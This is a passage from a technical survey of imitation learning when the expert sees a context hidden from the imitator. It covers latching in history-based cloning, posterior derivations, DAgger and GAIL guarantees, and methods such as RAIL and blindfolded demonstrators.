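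The tests compared corrected and ordinary sampling at β = 0.3 and β = 0.8, with five training runs each. Learning with demonstrations beat learning from rewards alone on all four tasks, with or without the correction. The shift had a strong effect on feeding, drinking and dressing, where the patient's size and movements determine where the robot must bring the spoon, cup or sleeve. Correcting for it often improved the results considerably. On the recommender task with a strong shift, the correction also helped the agent use the demonstrations. The paper gives these results as training curves, without a table of final scores.

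The comparison with learning from rewards alone is biased towards the demonstrations, because the expert was trained with a reward for getting closer to the goal, and the imitator was not. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing the robot where to go, which even demonstrations with the wrong mix of patients can do. The comparison between corrected and ordinary sampling is fairer, since both used the same recordings and rewards.

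The tested algorithm also differs from the one in Theorem 4. It adjusts λ during training to keep the reward and the imitation bonus on a similar scale, and searches for the weights with a general-purpose optimiser that tries up to 10,000 candidates. It measures distance by the χ² divergence, which worked best of those the paper tried, while the theorem's algorithm uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. 90% of the samples on the expert's side of the comparison came from the imitator's own runs, which weakened the influence of the demonstrations. This probably made the uncorrected version less vulnerable to the shift than plain matching would have been.

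## Inferring a hidden context from the history of the episode

An imitator that never sees the context may still be able to infer it from earlier steps. For example, a driver who can't see ice on the road will notice it after a few bends because the car slides. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study imitators whose policy π(a|h) depends on the history h, meaning all states and actions so far in the episode. They find that such an imitator may need to practise in the environment before it can use the history to infer the context.

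### Five arms, one of them correct

Their smallest example is a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of five actions, called arms. The context u decides which arm is correct for the whole episode. Pulling the correct arm earns 1, and pulling any other earns 0. The expert knows u and pulls the correct arm with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, it pulls one of the other four at random. After each pull a signal appears, positive for the correct arm and negative for the rest, but it is wrong with probability η. The recordings contain the pulls and the signals, but not the rewards or u.

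The imitator has to guess on its first pull. After that it could try different arms and watch the signals, since a wrong pull has no lasting consequences. Swamy and colleagues compared two imitators over 2,000 pulls. The first follows the rule that behavioural cloning would learn from unlimited demonstrations. For many values of ε and η, it repeats its first guess for the rest of the episode regardless of the signals, so it finds the correct arm about one time in five. The second follows the rule that an imitator would learn from its own episodes. It matches the expert's accuracy for every η except 1/2, where the signal is pure noise.

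Swamy and colleagues calculated both rules exactly instead of training neural networks, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. They call the repetition "latching", and other researchers call it "copycat behaviour".

### Whether past actions count as evidence

When the expert acts, the probability of a context u together with a history h is

P(u) · P(s₁) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ|sᵢ,u) T(sᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ₊₁|u)

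where the product runs over the steps so far and, in the bandit, the signal is part of the next state. When the imitator acts, π(aᵢ|hᵢ) replaces π_E(aᵢ|sᵢ,u). The imitator doesn't see u, so these new factors are the same for every u, and they cancel when we divide by the total over all contexts. The probability of each context given the history, called the posterior, is therefore

in the demonstrations: P(u|h) ∝ P(u) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ|sᵢ,u) T(sᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ₊₁|u)

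in the imitator's own episodes: P(u|h) ∝ P(u) · Πᵢ T(sᵢ,aᵢ,sᵢ₊₁|u)

Each formula is correct for its own data. The expert's pulls are strong evidence about the correct arm, but the imitator's pulls are interventions, so only the signals that follow them give information about u. Cloning learns the formula for the demonstrations and then applies it to the imitator's own episodes.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and η is 0.3. The imitator pulls arm 1 and gets a negative signal:

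| | Arm 1 | Each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being correct, before the pull | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Chance of a negative signal if this arm is correct | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the expert pulls arm 1 if this arm is correct | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Posterior if the pull is not evidence | 0.097 | 0.226 |
| Posterior if the pull is evidence | 0.794 | 0.051 |

The cloned imitator now assigns a fairly high probability to arm 1, although the only signal it has received was negative. If it averages the expert's policy over this posterior, it pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.72, compared with 0.11 for an imitator that does not treat its own pull as evidence.

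Each further pull of arm 1 multiplies its odds against any other arm by 0.9/0.025 = 36, while a negative signal divides them by only 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. For η below 1/2, the signals can overcome a wrong guess only if

(1 − η)/η > 4(1 − ε)/ε

which here requires η to be below 2.7%. This threshold follows from the two posteriors, and it accounts for the abrupt changes that Swamy and colleagues plot, where a slightly noisier signal takes cloning from the expert's accuracy to chance. It also explains why clumsier experts are easier to clone. If the expert errs half the time, the limit on η rises to 20%.

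DAgger (dataset aggregation) avoids the problem by having the imitator act and asking the expert what it would have done at each step. For a given history, the expert's answers are averaged over the contexts in which the imitator reached that history, so they match the correct posterior over contexts. GAIL also trains on the imitator's own episodes, but without querying the expert.

### Guarantees for long episodes

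Swamy and colleagues generalise the bandit result under two conditions:

- **Identifiability.** For every reward function of s, a and u that the imitator considers possible, some function of the history and the action approaches the same average value as the episode goes on. This has to hold whichever policy produced the history. In the bandit with η below 1/2, one can check whether the current pull is the arm with the largest share of positive signals, provided that the agent keeps trying every arm occasionally.
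- **Recoverability.** A constant C limits the total return that the expert would lose after one arbitrary wrong action. In the bandit C is at most 1. Where a mistake is fatal, C grows with the length of the episode.

Their theorem bounds the average gap per step, (expert's return − imitator's return)/N, with undiscounted returns, as the number of steps N goes to infinity. For GAIL, the gap is at most the mismatch that the discriminator can still detect late in the episode. For DAgger, it is at most C times the corresponding error. For cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at all steps.

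The argument for GAIL is short:

1. The average gap is the average, over all steps, of the difference in expected reward.
2. By identifiability, a function of the history can stand in for the reward, with an error that disappears over time.
3. The difference that remains at each step is at most the largest one the discriminator can find. The early steps contribute a fixed amount, and dividing it by N makes it vanish.

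The bound for cloning includes early errors because one early mistake can spoil the rest of the episode. Suppose a cloned policy walks along a cliff and, if it has not already fallen, falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error goes to zero, but its chance of surviving N steps is 1/(N + 1), so it almost surely falls eventually and loses all later reward. The published calculation for this example adds up the fall probabilities as though the policy could fall repeatedly, which gives an infinite average gap even though rewards are bounded. The corrected version still shows that a cloned policy can fail even when its error goes to zero.

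A time average also hides the reward an imitator loses while it is still inferring the context. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so an imitator that needs ten steps to identify the context may lose most of the discounted reward it could have earned.

### GAIL with a memory

To apply this to GAIL, replace the state with the history throughout. The policy becomes π(a|h), the discriminator D(h,a) and the occupancy ρ(h,a). The confounding term, which GAIL cannot detect, becomes

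Σ [ R̃(h,a) − R(h,a) ] ρ_π(h,a)

At the first pull in the bandit, R̃ is 0.9 for every arm and R is 0.2. After many informative signals, both are close to 1 for the correct arm and close to 0 for the others. The confounding term therefore shrinks as the history provides more information about the context.

However, a discriminator that reads the whole history can distinguish the imitator from the expert by its first guess, even after the imitator has become as accurate as the expert. With ε = 0.1, the expert's first pull and its current pull are the same arm in 81% of episodes. For an imitator that started with a guess and has since found the correct arm, the two pulls match in only 20%. The discriminator can always use this difference, so the mismatch never disappears and the theorem gives no guarantee. The training reward could even favour staying with the first guess.

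The remedy is to restrict the discriminator to a summary in which the early guesses no longer matter. In Swamy and colleagues' proof for the bandit, the discriminator can use only one function, which checks the share of positive signals. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore needs to know roughly which evidence identifies the context, much as the earlier methods needed a reward family.

Work on adversarial imitation from camera images uses a learned summary z of the history. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) proves that

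D( ρ_π(s,u,a), ρ_E(s,u,a) ) ≤ D( ρ_π(z,a), ρ_E(z,a) )

where D is any of a family of distances that includes the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Matching the occupancy of the summaries thus also matches the occupancy of the true states, including their hidden part u. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, extend this to returns for imitators that learn from video without recorded actions. If the reward depends only on the current and next true states, then

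|expert's return − imitator's return| ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV( ρ_π(z,z′), ρ_E(z,z′) )

where D_TV is half the total absolute difference, z′ is the next summary, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and the occupancies add up to 1. If the reward also depends on the action, the bound has an extra term, which video alone cannot determine.

Both results assume that, given z, the action carries no further information about the true state. An expert who acts on u violates this assumption. In the one-step coin example, z is constant and the two occupancies over z and a are identical, yet the imitator earns only half as much as the expert. The 2021 paper calls the assumption benign because an imitator can't compete with a policy that has more information. That is a reason to exclude privileged experts, but it means the bound does not apply when there is a hidden confounder. The assumption becomes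 approximately true once the history reveals the context, so the bounds are most useful late in an episode.

Giammarino and colleagues tested an imitator that saw the last three video frames, while the expert saw the full state. On a simulated running task, their method scored 618, compared with 640 for the expert and 133 for behavioral cloning. On a harder task, making a four-legged robot walk, their method scored 594 and the expert 970. Three frames show how fast a robot's limbs are moving, so the imitator could quickly infer most of what a single image hides. We can't tell from these results how the method would handle a context that takes hundreds of steps to emerge.

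### Trained policies that copy themselves

Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known to the expert but partly hidden from the imitator. The half cheetah's target lay between 0 and 3, and the imitator could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The ant's target lay between 0 and 1.5, and the imitator could see it only from step 200. The experts' average returns were 560 for the half cheetah and 300 for the ant. Each cloned imitator trained on 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. DAgger also used nine rounds of practice, with 20 new episodes per round for the half cheetah and 25 for the ant.

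Giving the imitators trained by behavioral cloning the last five steps of history lowered their returns on both robots. DAgger had no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. The paper shows the imitators' returns only as bars, averaged over four training runs. It didn't test GAIL on these robots, so the robot experiments don't test the paper's guarantee for reward matching.

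More recent robot policies have the same weakness. In the real-robot tests in *BPP* (2026), adding the raw history made performance worse than using the current image alone on two of four tasks, although all four required memory. The robots missed grasps and stalled after opening drawers. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) reports that on tasks that need no memory, a policy with 120 steps of history did much worse than one with 16 steps or none. Its method learns when to switch the memory off. *Workspace Models* (September 2026) still lists copying past actions as one way such policies fail. These robots may have failed for other reasons too, since a long history gives a network many misleading inputs and robot demonstrations are scarce.

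### Where the history does not help

Memory is no help when u changes independently at every step, like the gusts on the windy bridge. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure how much this matters. In their model the imitator's observation identifies the true state with probability at least 1 − δ and may otherwise be misleading. The imitator samples a state from its posterior and does what the expert would do there. If returns lie between 0 and 1, its loss is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of

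1 − (average probability of the most likely state)

When the true state evolves deterministically (the simplest case is a context that never changes), each observation adds to the earlier ones and this quantity shrinks quickly. The total loss is then at most a constant times δ, however long the episode. For an imitator that trains on its own episodes and remembers only the last L observations, the bound grows by 2N√S (8δ)^(L/2), where N is the number of steps and S is the number of states. With δ = 1%, 100 states and 100 steps, this extra term is above 1 for L = 4, which makes the bound useless, but below 0.01 for L = 10.

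Song and colleagues also construct an environment whose true state changes completely at random at every step. In this environment, the distance between the expert's trajectories and any imitator's is at least proportional to the smaller of 1 and δN, regardless of the memory's length.

Their simulations point the same way. Without random disturbances, DAgger gave the best results on all three walking and running tasks. When they added noise to the motors of a humanoid, DAgger no longer gained from a longer memory, and reinforcement learning overtook it at the higher noise levels. (If the noise also disturbs the recorded actions, past trajectories can serve as instruments, as in the method of Shao and colleagues.)

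Memory also doesn't help when the clues come after the decision they should inform. In the two-room example, an imitator that can't see the context has to choose a room before anything reveals where the reward is, so it succeeds half the time with or without memory.

In other tasks the clues exist, but only for an agent that looks for them, as in the earlier example of a goal at one end of a line. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give two more examples. In Corners, an agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 60 steps to reach the correct corner, which only the expert knows. In TunnelVision, the agent has to turn round to see obstacles that the expert sees without turning. The table adds CollectHealth, a more complex object-collecting task. The original experts succeeded every time, and the imitators' success rates in percent were:

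| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| DAgger | 38 | 15 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning without an expert | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| RAIL | 100 | 100 | 98 |

An agent can easily solve Corners without an expert by walking to one corner and then following the edge of the grid, which takes it past all four corners within 28 steps. But the expert always heads straight for the target, so neither its demonstrations nor the actions it labels for DAgger show this route. The imitation methods matched or approached the expert's performance when Mammadov and colleagues gave them the expert's observations, so missing information was the main cause of their failures.

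These results don't contradict the guarantee for DAgger, which assumes that the context is identifiable. Identifiability requires the imitator to receive clues about the context whichever policy it follows. That condition fails in the grid, where an agent that stays near the middle learns nothing about the corners.

### Changing the expert instead

RAIL, the method in the table's last row, prevents the expert from using private information. It trains two encoder networks, one for the expert's observations and one for the imitator's, to produce nearly the same code from observations of the same moment. The expert learns the task by reinforcement learning using only its code, and the imitator then runs the same policy on its own code. In Corners, a network trained to predict the target corner from the expert's code was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

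The separation is easy to break. When Mammadov and colleagues let the expert's reinforcement learning adjust the encoders, private information leaked into the code, and the imitator's success rate in Corners fell to 28%. They have no proof that the code excludes everything the imitator can't see. The method also requires control over the expert's training, so it doesn't apply to recordings of doctors or drivers.

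Researchers can hide the information from human experts while they demonstrate. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to steer a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes, and masked the shape of the hole on their screens. The operators had to find the fit by trial and error, while the recordings kept the full images. Policies were trained on two shapes and tested on two new ones. The policy cloned from operators with an unmasked view succeeded in 20% and 17% of attempts on the new shapes, compared with 100% and 96% for the policy cloned from operators with the masked view.

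They aimed to make policies work on new tasks, which is a different problem from hidden confounding, but the masked operators demonstrated the kind of search that a fully informed expert leaves out. Hiding too much hurts performance. When heavy visual noise replaced the mask, the operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the cloned policy succeeded 21% and 54% of the time on the unfamiliar shapes. In a task like the coin example, where no search can reveal u, a blindfold would close the gap only by lowering the expert's performance to the imitator's level.

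Song and colleagues found a milder intervention that doesn't remove any of the expert's information. They trained experts with more motor noise than the imitator would face, which encourages the experts to act similarly in similar states, so mistaking one state for another matters less. When the real task had a noise level of 0.2, the best expert to imitate was one trained with more noise than that. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for a simulated dog, and it disappeared when the real task had no noise.
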